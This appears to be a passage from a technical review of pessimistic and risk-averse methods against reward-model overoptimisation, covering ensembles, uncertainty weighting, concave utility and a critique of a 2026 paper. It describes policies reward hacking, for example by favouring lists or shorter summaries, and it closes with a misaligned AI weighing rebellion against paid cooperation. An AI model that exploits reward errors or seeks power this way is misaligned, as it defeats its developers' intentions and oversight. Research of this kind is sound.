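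A comparison with a single reward model can't isolate the effect of pessimism, because averaging several models improves selection even without a deduction. Suppose true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, each model's errors also have a standard deviation of 1, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5. The error in the average of $K$ models then has a variance of

$$0.5 + \frac{0.5}{K},$$

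which is 0.6 for five models. If the rewards and errors are normal, choosing the best of 16 responses by one model's score gives an average true reward of 1.25, and choosing by the average of five models gives 1.40. An unlimited number of models would give only 1.44, because the shared part of the error never averages out. Taking the lowest of the five scores would do slightly worse than averaging them, since here the average contains everything the scores reveal about the true reward. To show that pessimism helps, an experiment has to compare the minimum with the average of the same models.

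Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on helpful dialogue and two kinds of summarisation. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in later training. But neither kind eliminated reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a reward model's errors. As optimisation continued, the dialogue policy wrote more of its answers as lists, and the policy trained to write factually accurate news summaries wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers. All the models in the ensemble rewarded these habits, so disagreement between them did not reveal the errors.

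### A reward model trained to be pessimistic

Xu and colleagues tested their adversarially trained reward model, described earlier, on summaries of Reddit posts. All their policies and reward models had about a billion parameters. The measure of success was how often a 32-billion-parameter language model preferred the policy's summary to one written by a person.

For best-of-n selection, the win rates in per cent were:

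| Number of samples | Ordinary reward model | Pessimistic reward model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 28.4 | 38.2 |
| 32 | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| 64 | 32.0 | 39.2 |
| 128 | 34.2 | 36.8 |

The pessimistic model had a higher win rate than the ordinary model at every sample size, but its lead shrank from 9.8 points at 16 samples to 2.6 points at 128. The ordinary model's win rate rose with the number of samples, so there was no overoptimisation to prevent in this range. The extra training may instead have made the reward model better at ranking the responses that this policy tends to write, because it repeatedly uses new responses from the policy rather than a fixed set of comparisons.

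The experiments with PPO include a reference penalty, so they say more about whether pessimism can replace one:

| Reward model | Reference penalty | Win rate (%) | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2 | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0 | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8 | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, optimising the ordinary reward model ruined the policy, while optimising the pessimistic one gave the highest win rate of the four. This is good evidence that the extra training removed errors that PPO would otherwise exploit. It also shows that a policy can move far from its reference and still write good summaries.

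But the pessimistic reward model without a penalty beat the ordinary one with a penalty by only 0.6 points. The ordinary reward model was tested with only one strength of penalty and with none, which gave divergences of 9.2 and 192.6. A weaker penalty might have done better than either. So the experiment shows that pessimism can replace a reference penalty on this task, but not that it works better. Using both gave a lower win rate than using either alone, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign of too much pessimism.

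They also compared the pessimistic policy with six others, including PPO with a reference penalty. It won between 50.1 and 72.0 per cent of the time. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, it scored 98.3 for positive sentiment, compared with 91.8 for PPO with the penalty and 95.0 for direct preference optimisation. The same model supplied the training preferences and measured the sentiment, so the true reward was known exactly. The advantage is larger on this task, but the task is much simpler than writing a good summary.

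The method doesn't estimate uncertainty, so none of these results is evidence that uncertainty estimates help. This may be an advantage when ensemble members share an error, because the training can lower an overrated score even when the models agree. But it can also lower the score of an excellent response for which there is little data.

### Inference-time pessimism

Inference-time methods change how a system selects among responses and leave the language model as it is. *From Curiosity to Caution* describes a 2025 method of this kind by Huang and colleagues, known as inference-time pessimism. It penalises the policy for moving away from the base model, but measures the distance by the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. The chi-squared divergence is

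$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1.$$

The sum has the same form as the coverage coefficient $C^*$, with the base model in place of the distribution that produced the data. It becomes very large if the new policy often gives a response that the base model almost never gives.

If the penalty is $\beta/2$ times this divergence, the best policy gives each response the probability

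$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A high score therefore raises a response's probability in proportion, whereas under a KL penalty it does so exponentially. Suppose a flawed response has a probability of one in a million and a score of 10, every other response scores 0, and $\beta = 0.5$. The KL penalty lets the flawed response take over, with a probability of 99.8 per cent. The chi-squared penalty raises its probability only to 21 in a million. The two coefficients don't have the same meaning, but no choice of coefficient gives the penalties the same shape.

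According to *From Curiosity to Caution*, which shares an author with the earlier work, this method's performance didn't decline as the number of samples grew. But for most pairs of language model and reward model, it struggled to beat ordinary best-of-n with the best number of samples. That standard is demanding. A developer who can't measure the true reward doesn't know the best number, so a method that doesn't get worse as samples are added can be useful even if its peak performance is no higher.

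Xu and colleagues also tried inference-time pessimism, but with 64 samples instead of the 8,192 used in the original work. The win rate was low, and they left the method out of their comparison because using fewer samples probably put it at a disadvantage.

Despite its name, the method has no separate estimate of how uncertain each reward is. It treats two responses alike if they have the same score and the same probability under the base model, even if one resembles thousands of training examples and the other none. Its results are evidence for a particular kind of reference penalty, not for a margin based on the spread.

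### A penalty for unfamiliar responses

*From Curiosity to Caution* tested the prediction-error penalty described earlier. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model trained on general conversations scored them. The true reward was whether the answer was correct. Correctness is a better standard than a second reward model's score, because the second model might share the first one's mistakes.

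The small network that measures unfamiliarity learned only from answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The paper also tested it on MATH-500, which contains harder mathematics, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the accuracy in per cent at the best number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512 samples:

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Reward model and penalty |
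|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 81.3, 80.3 | 82.6, 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 13.6, 11.9 | 12.3, 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 22.9, 22.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty almost stopped the decline. The paper reports a gain of 15.5 per cent over the reward model's final accuracy, but this figure appears to come from comparing the combined method's best result, 82.6, with the reward model's result at 512 samples, 71.5. When both methods use 512 samples, the gain is 9.6 points, or about 13 per cent.

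The penalty-only column makes the result hard to interpret as pessimism. Selecting by the penalty alone means choosing the answer that looks most familiar, without using the reward model's score. At 512 samples on GSM8K, this produced 8.8 of the 9.6 points of improvement. On the other two benchmarks, adding the reward model's score made the results worse. This method can't correct the score for uncertainty because it doesn't use the score, so most of the benefit seems to come from choosing typical answers.

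Typical answers may be better for reasons unrelated to the reward model. If a language model usually solves a problem correctly, an answer that resembles most of its answers is more likely to be right. Typical answers may also be more likely to follow the required format. GSM8K answers had to end with the result in a set form, and the paper notes that many responses had the right number but not this form. The penalty tended to remove these responses.

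The earlier comparison with a random network's features is the best evidence that the choice of uncertainty signal matters. Without the reward score, accuracy at 512 samples was 79.8 per cent with the reward model's features and 72.9 per cent with random features. The reward model alone reached 71.2 per cent in the same test. So a penalty for just any kind of novelty is not enough. But this doesn't show that the prediction error tracks errors in the reward, because features that capture whether an answer is well formatted could produce the same difference.

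More accurate predictors weren't better at detecting unfamiliar answers either. Larger networks roughly halved the prediction error on typical answers but gave final accuracies of 78.4 to 80.2 per cent, compared with 81.3 to 82.2 per cent for simpler networks. According to the paper, the larger networks also predicted unfamiliar answers well, so these no longer stood out. Developers therefore can't choose a network just by how well it fits its training data, and need examples with known true rewards, at least to check it.

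The paper also compares the penalty with inference-time pessimism and two other ways of softening best-of-n selection, and describes the penalty as more robust. But it doesn't adjust the methods to move equally far from the base model, so the comparison can't show whether a reference penalty of equal strength would work as well. Combining the penalty with the other methods gave about the same stability as the penalty alone.

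A theorem in the paper gives one set of conditions under which such a penalty must help. It assumes that the reward model is right about the features that typical answers vary in, and makes errors only on features outside that range. Let $q$ be the standard deviation of those errors divided by the standard deviation of the true reward. Best-of-n then obtains, on average, a fraction

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+q^2}}$$

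of the true reward of the best available answer, or 71 per cent if $q = 1$. The shortfall grows with the number of samples, while a suitable penalty keeps it below a fixed limit. But in this model the true reward from ordinary best-of-n still rises as samples are added, so the theorem doesn't explain the decline in the experiments. It also requires the weight on the penalty to be at least as large as the reward model's sensitivity to the misleading features, which a developer wouldn't normally know.

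### Weighting rewards by their uncertainty

The ten-model test by Banerjee and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows that disagreement varies a great deal between responses, which is what allows a margin to change a ranking. The variance of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses averaged 2.37 on ordinary chat prompts, 1.56 on safety prompts and 0.80 on hard chat prompts, and was lower still on reasoning prompts. It also varied within each group. For ordinary chat prompts the median was only 1.38, so a minority of prompts produced much of the disagreement.

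Banerjee and colleagues measure risk as the probability that optimisation leaves the policy with a lower true reward than it started with. Their example has three options that the policy initially chooses equally often. In 1,000 simulated sets of scores, optimising the scores directly made the policy worse 39 per cent of the time. Taking the noise into account reduced this to 0.15 per cent, or one or two cases. The example shows how large the effect can be, but its design favours caution because the worst option also has the noisiest score.

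Their general method makes no deduction for uncertainty. It replaces the reward $R(x,y)$ with

$$S(x,y) = \frac{R(x,y) - c_x}{\sigma^2(x,y)},$$

where $\sigma^2(x,y)$ is the variance of the reward estimate and $c_x$ is the average reward for the prompt, with more reliable scores counting for more. If the noise is normal and independent between responses, and the policy changes only slightly, moving it in proportion to $S$ gives the lowest possible risk. A proof covers correlated noise too, with a more general formula.

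Suppose a prompt has three responses: a steady one with a score of 1.0 and a variance of 0.04, an uncertain one with a score of 1.3 and a variance of 1.0, and an ordinary one with a score of 0 and a variance of 0.04. The average $c_x$ is 0.52, and the new scores are 12.1, 0.8 and −12.9. Training would strongly favour the steady response, as a pessimistic rule would. But if the uncertain response had scored −2.0, its new score would be about −2.5, well above the ordinary response's −11.3, whereas a pessimistic rule would rank it last.

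The method is closer to belief correction than to a margin. When the noise in a score is much larger than the real differences between responses, belief correction also moves each score towards the average, leaving a difference from the average that is roughly inversely proportional to the variance. When scores are accurate, belief correction hardly changes them, but this method still gives the most accurate ones far more weight. This method is designed to avoid doing worse than the starting policy, so it can favour a small, reliable improvement over a larger, less reliable one.

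In Banerjee and colleagues' simulations with 50 to 1,000 options, this approach made the policy worse in 5 to 7 per cent of cases, compared with 16 to 19 per cent when they ignored the noise. The variance penalty made it worse in 17 to 20 per cent of cases with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 20 to 33 per cent with $\lambda = 1$. The noise was as likely to raise a score as to lower it and was unrelated to the true reward. Subtracting the variance therefore corrected no bias and pushed the policy away from noisy options that might have been good.

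The advantage was smaller when the reference policy strongly preferred some options. With a very uneven reference policy and distance measured by KL divergence, weighting by variance reduced the risk only from 41 to 37 per cent. Ignoring the noise but measuring distance as the sum of squared changes in probability gave a risk of 19 per cent. Language models' probabilities are also very uneven, because most possible responses have almost no probability.

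In the tests on language models, an ensemble of twenty reward models, each with a billion parameters, estimated the variances. A separate reward model trained on human judgements served as the true reward. Each of 512 prompts had 16 candidate responses. When all the candidates started out equally likely, the risk was 23.5 per cent with the variance-weighted reward, 29.2 per cent with the ordinary reward and 31.0 per cent with the variance penalty. When the most likely candidate started with 20 times the probability of the least likely one, the risks were 27.3, 31.8 and 30.8 per cent respectively.

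Banerjee and colleagues then trained two larger models with PPO, using the same set of limits on how far the policy could move for each method. The table gives the probability, in per cent, that the trained policy was worse than the original:

| Model | Reward used in training | Limit 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia-1.4B | Ordinary | 15.5 | 16.2 | 20.2 | 26.7 | 37.8 |
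| Pythia-1.4B | Variance penalty | 15.7 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 26.3 | 37.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Variance-weighted | 14.8 | 16.3 | 18.7 | 21.5 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 27.7 | 36.3 | 47.2 | 55.3 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Variance penalty | 26.7 | 33.8 | 46.2 | 53.5 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Variance-weighted | 7.0 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 4.7 |

This is the clearest comparison between a method that uses uncertainty and a simple limit on movement. For Qwen, a tighter limit doesn't explain the improvement, because ordinary PPO had a risk of 27.7 per cent at the tightest limit, while the variance-weighted method had a risk of 4.7 per cent at the loosest. For Pythia, a tight limit worked about as well as the variance-weighted method. Ordinary PPO at a limit of 0.5 had a risk of 15.5 per cent, close to that method's best result.

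These figures show how often each method makes the policy worse, but not how much reward it gains. A method that almost always gains 0.01 points has a lower risk than one that gains 1 point 95 per cent of the time and loses a little otherwise. A developer who wants the highest average reward can't choose between the methods from these figures alone.

The variance penalty performed about the same as ordinary PPO, even though it also used the estimated variances. It had a lower risk at seven of the ten settings, but never by more than 2.5 percentage points. Its weight of 0.1 may have been too small to matter. If the scores were on the same 20-point scale as in the ten-model test, a variance of 4 would lower a score by only 0.4 points. The larger weight did worse in the simulations, but Banerjee and colleagues report no PPO run with it. The result is therefore evidence against the penalty at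 a weight of 0.1, but it doesn't show how a larger weight would perform on language models.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the accuracy of the variance estimates. Dividing by the variance rescales the reward too, which gives some prompts and responses much more influence on training than others. The main comparison has no run that keeps this rescaling but assigns the variances to the wrong responses. The Qwen result is therefore strong evidence that the method works as a whole, but weaker evidence that the uncertainty signal contributes to the improvement.

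### A claim that conservative training backfires

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that cautious training can make later reward hacking worse. They trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model, by direct preference optimisation on the UltraFeedback comparisons, setting the strength of the reference penalty, $\beta$, to 0.310, 1.000 or 2.379. They then trained each policy further on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three smaller reward models as the reward. They measured the true reward as the share of correct answers.

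Their measure of damage was 31.1 for the lowest $\beta$, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the highest. They conclude from this that more pessimism in the first stage leads to more reward hacking in the second.

The experiment varies the reference penalty, but its training objective never includes the disagreement between the reward models. The results therefore can't show what happens when a system subtracts a margin for that uncertainty. The strength of the penalty in the second stage also depends on $\beta$, so a policy with a high $\beta$ in the first stage had a higher coefficient in the second stage too. This means the experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages.

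The statistical test doesn't support the claim either. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation between $\beta$ and damage, with a p-value below 0.05. But three results have only six possible orders, so the predicted order would occur one time in six if $\beta$ had no effect. An exact test therefore can't give a p-value below about 0.17. A common approximation gives a p-value of zero whenever the ranks agree perfectly, even with three points, which may explain the reported result.

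The measure of damage has a more serious problem. It starts from the gap

$$G(t) = \frac{\text{learned reward at step } t}{|\text{learned reward at the start}|} - \frac{\text{accuracy at step } t}{\text{accuracy at the start}},$$

with a tiny constant added to each denominator to avoid division by zero. The measure adds up the gap over training but counts only the times when it is positive.

This gap depends on the zero point of the learned reward, which is arbitrary. If the learned reward rises from 1 to 2, the first term also rises from 1 to 2. Adding 9 to every score changes no preferences, but the learned reward then rises from 10 to 11, and the first term rises only from 1 to 1.1. If the learned reward starts at −1, the gap is −2 before any training.

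Sahoo and colleagues found that the gap was negative most of the time, and they interpret this as the learned reward overestimating true performance. But by their definition, a negative gap means that accuracy grew more than the learned reward did, each relative to its starting value. This is the opposite of the pattern they set out to measure, though even this interpretation is unreliable because the learned reward's zero is arbitrary.

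In the run with the lowest $\beta$, the gap fell as low as −3 million, probably because accuracy started at zero. The constant in the denominator is about 0.00000012, and dividing a later accuracy of 36 per cent by it gives 3 million. If so, the gap in that run could be positive only when accuracy was again zero, and the run would tend to have a low damage score regardless of the reward models. This could produce part of the reported trend without any difference in reward hacking.

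The proposed explanation also conflicts with the paper's own mathematics and measurements. It assumes that a higher $\beta$ lowers the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over responses. But the paper's proof concludes that entropy stays the same or rises as $\beta$ rises. The proof also omits a term that depends on the reference policy, so it holds only if that policy gives every response the same probability. In that case, entropy is higher at a very large $\beta$, which leaves the policy equal to the reference, than at a very small $\beta$, which concentrates probability on the highest-scoring responses.

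The measured entropies fell slightly as $\beta$ rose, as the explanation predicts, but all three were between about 0.81 and 0.82. During the second stage, the policy with the highest $\beta$ gained a little entropy, although the explanation predicts that it would lose the most. The average distance between the policies' responses and the reward model's training data fell from about 0.175 at the lowest $\beta$ to 0.163 at the highest, which contradicts the next step of the explanation, that cautious policies write responses unlike that data.

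Disagreement between the reward models rose with $\beta$, from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09. This fits the explanation, but disagreement rose most between the lowest and middle settings, while damage rose most between the middle and highest. Sahoo and colleagues also derive an optimal $\beta$ of 1.08 from a curve with three adjustable parameters. Such a curve can pass exactly through three increasing points like these, and they caution that the perfect fit is weak evidence for the curve's shape.

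## Caution that comes from diminishing returns

A system can prefer the steady response without subtracting anything for uncertainty if it values each extra point of reward less than the one before. It still maximises an average, but it averages the value of the reward instead of the reward itself.

### Jensen's inequality

Let $u(r)$ be the value of a reward $r$. With diminishing returns, the graph of $u$ rises but gets flatter, and mathematicians call such a function concave. For an uncertain reward $R$, Jensen's inequality then gives

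$$\mathbb{E}[u(R)] \le u(\mathbb{E}[R]).$$

The average value of an uncertain reward is therefore never higher than the value of its average. A concave graph never rises above its tangent at the average reward, $m$, so $u(r) \le u(m) + u'(m)(r - m)$ for every $r$, where $u'(m)$ is the slope at $m$. Averaging both sides gives the result, because the deviations $r - m$ average to zero.

If a reward $r$ has value $u(r) = 1 - e^{-r}$, a response with an equal chance of a reward of 0 or 2 has an average value of 0.432, the mean of 0 and 0.865. A response with a certain reward of 1 has a value of 0.632, so it ranks higher, although both responses have an average reward of 1. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) writes the certainty equivalent as $u^{-1}(\mathbb{E}[u(R)])$, which is the certain reward with the same value as the uncertain one. Here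 it is 0.57, so the risk premium, the difference between the average reward and the certainty equivalent, is 0.43.

### The size of the premium

In the 1960s the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt found an approximation that shows what the premium depends on. Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026), in *Neilson's Weak vs. Strong Loss Aversion*, explain that it combines two expansions of $u$, one for the uncertain reward and one for its certainty equivalent. If the reward has a mean of $m$ and a small spread $s$, its average value is about

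$$\mathbb{E}[u(R)] \approx u(m) + \tfrac{1}{2}u''(m)\,s^2,$$

where $u''(m)$ measures how fast the slope changes. The slope itself drops out, again because the deviations average zero. If $\pi$ is the premium, the certainty equivalent is $m - \pi$, and its value is about $u(m) - \pi\,u'(m)$. The two values are equal by definition, so

$$\pi \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,A(m)\,s^2, \qquad A(m) = -\frac{u''(m)}{u'(m)}.$$

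The premium is about half the curvature coefficient, $A$, times the variance. Dividing by the slope makes $A$ independent of the scale of $u$. If a developer multiplies $u$ by ten, $A$ and the system's choices stay the same.

For $u(r) = 1 - e^{-r}$, the coefficient is 1 everywhere. The approximation gives a premium of 0.5 for the response worth 0 or 2, while the exact premium is 0.43. For a response worth 0.9 or 1.1, both figures are about 0.005. With other curves, caution depends on how high the reward already is. For $u(r) = \log r$, the coefficient is $1/r$, so a standard deviation of 0.2 gives a premium of about 0.02 points when the average reward is 1 and 0.002 when it is 10.

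### The steady and uncertain responses again

For the exponential curve and normal beliefs, the approximation becomes exact. The average of $e^{-R}$ is then $e^{-m + s^2/2}$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[u(R)] = 1 - e^{-(m - s^2/2)}, \qquad \text{certainty equivalent} = m - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2.$$

The steady response, with an average of 1.0 and a spread of 0.2, has a certainty equivalent of 0.98. The uncertain response, with an average of 1.3 and a spread of 1.0, has a certainty equivalent of 0.80. A variance penalty of 0.5 would give the same scores, but the system's decision rule has no penalty. The system picks the steady response because its average value is higher, at 0.62 compared with 0.55. A developer who used this curve and also subtracted half the variance would penalise the same uncertainty twice, and the scores would fall to 0.96 and 0.30.

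The curved objective no longer matches the variance penalty when beliefs are lopsided. The response with a 10 per cent chance of a reward of 10, and otherwise 0, had a variance-penalised score of −3.5, but its certainty equivalent under the exponential curve is 0.11. Because $u$ always rises with reward, a curved objective can't rank a response below its worst outcome. However, it penalises rare disasters more heavily than the variance penalty does. If the response instead has a 10 per cent chance of a reward of −10, the variance is the same, but the variance-penalised score is −5.5 and the certainty equivalent is −7.7.

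A developer also has to decide whether the curve applies to each response's reward or to the total. Suppose it applies to the total, and the system gives the uncertain response ten times. If the ten errors are independent, the total has a mean of 13 and a variance of 10, so its certainty equivalent is 8, or 0.8 per response as before. If the reward model makes the same error every time, the variance rises to 100 and the certainty equivalent falls to −37. Giving the steady response ten times has a certainty equivalent of 8 even if its errors repeat. Repeated errors are therefore a strong reason for caution when returns diminish in the total, although they were no reason for it when value was linear in reward.

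### Small risks

A smooth curve and a confidence bound differ most when the uncertainty is small. The table compares the premium from $u(r) = 1 - e^{-r}$ with the deduction in a lower confidence bound with $k = 1$, for normal beliefs:

| Spread | Premium from the curve | Deduction in the bound |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

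Cutting the spread to a tenth of its size cuts the risk premium from a concave utility curve to a hundredth, but it cuts the amount that a lower confidence bound deducts only to a tenth. Economists call the curve's behaviour second-order risk aversion and the bound's first-order. Segal and Spivak (1990) contrast the two in *First order versus second order risk aversion*.

Epstein and Zin (1990), in *'First-order' risk aversion*, trace the second-order case to smoothness. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, and a straight line produces no premium. The remaining premium comes from the curve's slight bend and is proportional to the variance. A confidence bound, by definition, subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, and that multiple stays the same as the range of outcomes shrinks.

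A system that uses the curve will accept some improvements that a system using the bound rejects. Suppose a response beats its alternative by an average of 0.3 spreads. If the spread is 1, the curve gives the gain a certainty equivalent of $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$ and the bound gives it a score of −0.7, so both systems reject the response. If the spread is 0.1, the average gain is 0.03. The curve then gives $0.03 - 0.005 = 0.025$ and the bound gives −0.07, so only the system with the curve accepts the response. The system with the bound would reject a gain of 0.3 spreads at any scale, and could turn down a long series of small improvements that were nearly certain to add up to a large one.

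A curve with a sharp corner can produce first-order risk aversion too. If every point below zero counts double, an even chance of gaining or losing $t$ points is as bad as losing $t/4$ for certain, however small $t$ is. Vaidanis and Kountouris describe a steeper slope for losses than for gains as loss aversion. But the corner matters only for gambles with outcomes on both sides of it, whereas a confidence bound applies a deduction at every level of reward.

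### A robot with two possible goals

Diminishing returns can also stop a system from acting only on its most probable guess. Suppose a robot is on a row of three squares and can move one square or stay where it is each turn. Its true reward is either 1 point for each turn on the left square or 1 point for each turn on the right square. The robot gives these possibilities probabilities of 50.1 and 49.9 per cent, and it will never find out which is correct. A turn on the left is worth 0.501 points on average and a turn on the right 0.499, so a robot that maximises expected reward will go left and stay there for ever.

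If the rewards really are linear, this policy is not a mistake, although it looks like overoptimisation because a difference of 0.2 percentage points makes one of the two goals irrelevant. Suppose that, before anyone weighs the evidence, each goal is equally likely to turn out to be the more probable one. Each goal then yields more reward on average if the robot commits to the more probable one than if it keeps crossing between them, because crossing wastes turns on the middle square.

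Now suppose that after $n$ turns on a square, the next turn there gives $1/(1 + \log n)$ points instead of 1, if that square is the right one. The reward falls slowly, to 0.13 after a thousand turns and 0.07 after a million, but these diminishing returns are enough to change the best policy. Over a thousand turns, staying on the left earns about 151 points if the left goal is correct and nothing otherwise, for an average of 75.5. Dividing the turns evenly earns about 85 points whichever goal is correct, ignoring the loss from crossing. The robot therefore does better by hedging, even though it doesn't deduct points for uncertainty.

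If the robot also gives slightly less weight to later turns, which ensures that a best policy exists, it will return to both squares infinitely often, as long as it gives neither goal a probability of zero. But the wait can be very long. If the robot is 99 per cent confident in the left goal, a first turn on the right is worth less than another turn on the left until it has spent about $10^{42}$ turns on the left. Its behaviour is balanced only if the returns diminish fast enough for its beliefs.

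One interpretation of this example is that people fear overoptimisation partly because they know their values have diminishing returns, while the problems they analyse have linear rewards. A world with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with ordinary amounts of both. A linear objective can give the two worlds the same score, and an optimiser will then choose the extreme one if it takes even slightly fewer resources.

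Diminishing returns explain the fear of extreme outcomes better than they explain the measured failures of reward models. Passing a proxy's score through a rising curve doesn't change the ranking of responses, so best-of-n selection would suffer the same decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Curvature matters when the system averages over several possible rewards, combines several goods, or trades reward against a penalty, but it can't make up for a true goal that the system leaves out.

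Another objection is that nobody knows the right curve. If the estimated curve makes returns diminish too slowly, a milder version of the original problem remains. Averaging over the possible curves helps less than one might expect, because the straightest curve tends to dominate at high rewards. Suppose the value of a reward is equally likely to be $r$ or $\log(1 + r)$. At a reward of 1,000, an extra point adds 1 under the first curve and about 0.001 under the second, for an average of about 0.5. At a million points the average is still about 0.5. The system therefore behaves almost as if returns were constant, despite a 50% chance that they have nearly vanished. This is not a reason to prefer explicit margins, since developers know no more about the right size of a margin, but developers who replace a margin with a curve must still judge how quickly returns diminish.

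### Curves applied to reward scores

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) derives a curve for language models from a probability. It treats each response as either good or not, and takes the logarithm of the probability that it is good as the value to maximise. Because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, the method first subtracts the score of a reference response, $r^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$, and uses

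$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Improving a response from 5 points below the reference level to 4 below raises the value by 0.99. Going from the reference level to 1 point above it adds 0.38, and going from 4 points above to 5 adds only 0.01. The curvature coefficient is $\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the score relative to the reference. It is close to 0 for very bad responses, one half at the reference level and close to 1 for very good ones.

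With the reference at zero, averaging this curve over the beliefs in the main example gives the steady response a certainty equivalent of about 0.99 and the uncertain response about 0.96, so the steady one wins narrowly. But the formula takes a single score for each response, and a score of 1.3 still ranks above 1.0 after the transformation. The curve creates an aversion to uncertainty about the reward only if a developer transforms each plausible reward before averaging.

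Even with a single score, the transformation limits how much a policy can gain by exploiting it. Under a KL penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\sigma(z)^{1/\beta}$, and $\sigma(z)$ can't exceed 1. In the earlier example, a flawed response rose from a probability of one in a million to 99.8 per cent with the original scores. With transformed scores, it would rise only to 4 in a million. This protection doesn't require an estimate of uncertainty, but it would hold back a rare response that really deserved a score of 10 just as much.

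The transformation also changes how several scores combine. Suppose one response scores 2 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, and another scores 6 and −2, all relative to the reference. Both responses total 4 before the transformation. Afterwards the totals are −0.25 and −2.13, so a large surplus in helpfulness no longer makes up for a failure in safety.

### Curves applied across criteria

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, use curvature for this second purpose. Their method trains a language model on several rewards at once, such as the separate items in a list of grading criteria. It first puts the scores on a common scale, by measuring how far each response lies above or below the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. It then combines the $M$ standardised scores, $Z_1, \dots, Z_M$, into a soft minimum:

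$$-\frac{1}{k}\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-k Z_j}\Big).$$

The result is close to the plain average when $k$ is near zero, and approaches the lowest score as $k$ grows. When the scores differ only slightly, the result is about their average minus $k/2$ times their variance. The formula is the certainty equivalent for an exponential curve, with criteria in place of possible rewards. If $k = 1$, scores of 1 and 1 combine to 1, while scores of 3 and −1, which have the same average, combine to −0.33.

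The variance here measures how unevenly a response scores across different criteria, and it would exist even if every score were perfectly accurate. A system trained this way is averse to uneven responses, but not necessarily to responses whose quality is uncertain.

Montero and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on medical questions, each with between 5 and 17 criteria, and tested the results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with their own grading criteria. The table gives the average over five runs of the best score during training, followed by the score at the end:

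| Way of combining the criteria | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average | 0.178, 0.111 | 0.192, 0.022 | 0.207, 0.042 |
| Soft minimum | 0.180, 0.154 | 0.214, 0.152 | 0.254, 0.217 |
| Lowest score | 0.180, 0.136 | 0.190, 0.041 | 0.243, 0.157 |
| Average minus variance | 0.172, 0.023 | 0.215, 0.160 | 0.222, 0.153 |
| One overall grade instead | 0.167, 0.072 | 0.196, 0.160 | 0.242, 0.143 |

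The soft minimum raised the peak only modestly, and in the smallest model it did not clearly raise it at all. Its main benefit was a smaller decline afterwards. At 7 billion parameters, subtracting the variance and asking the judge for one overall grade both gave slightly higher final scores than the soft minimum, so the curve was not the only way to limit the decline. Montero and colleagues chose the strength of the curve from single runs of the 7-billion-parameter model on the same benchmark. In those runs, the final score rose and fell erratically as $k$ increased.

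This kind of caution can give an unreliable criterion too much influence. When the researchers flipped half the judgements on one criterion at random, taking the lowest score gave that criterion 2.1 times its equal share of influence, and the soft minimum gave it 1.2 times. Belief correction would have given it less influence, because its scores carried almost no information. The test scores changed by less than 0.01 in either direction, but the errors were independent of the responses, so a policy could not exploit them.

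### Diminishing returns in money and computing power

A further proposal applies curvature to what an AI system might own. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues that developers should train AI systems to place diminishing value on resources, such as money and computing power. The aim is a safeguard against misaligned systems, whose goals differ from the ones their developers intended. Its suggested curve is

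$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w},$$

where $w$ is the system's wealth in dollars, including expected future payments. With its illustrative value of $\alpha = 0.01$, an even chance of \$100 or nothing is worth a sure \$38. The system would still take a 75 per cent chance of \$600 over a sure \$5.

Suppose a misaligned system believes that a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. Its utility can't exceed 1, however much it seizes, so rebelling has an expected utility of at most 0.5. If people offer it \$394 to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that they will pay, cooperating has an expected utility slightly above 0.5. A system with the same beliefs that valued resources linearly would have to be offered about 98 per cent of everything it could seize before it preferred to cooperate.

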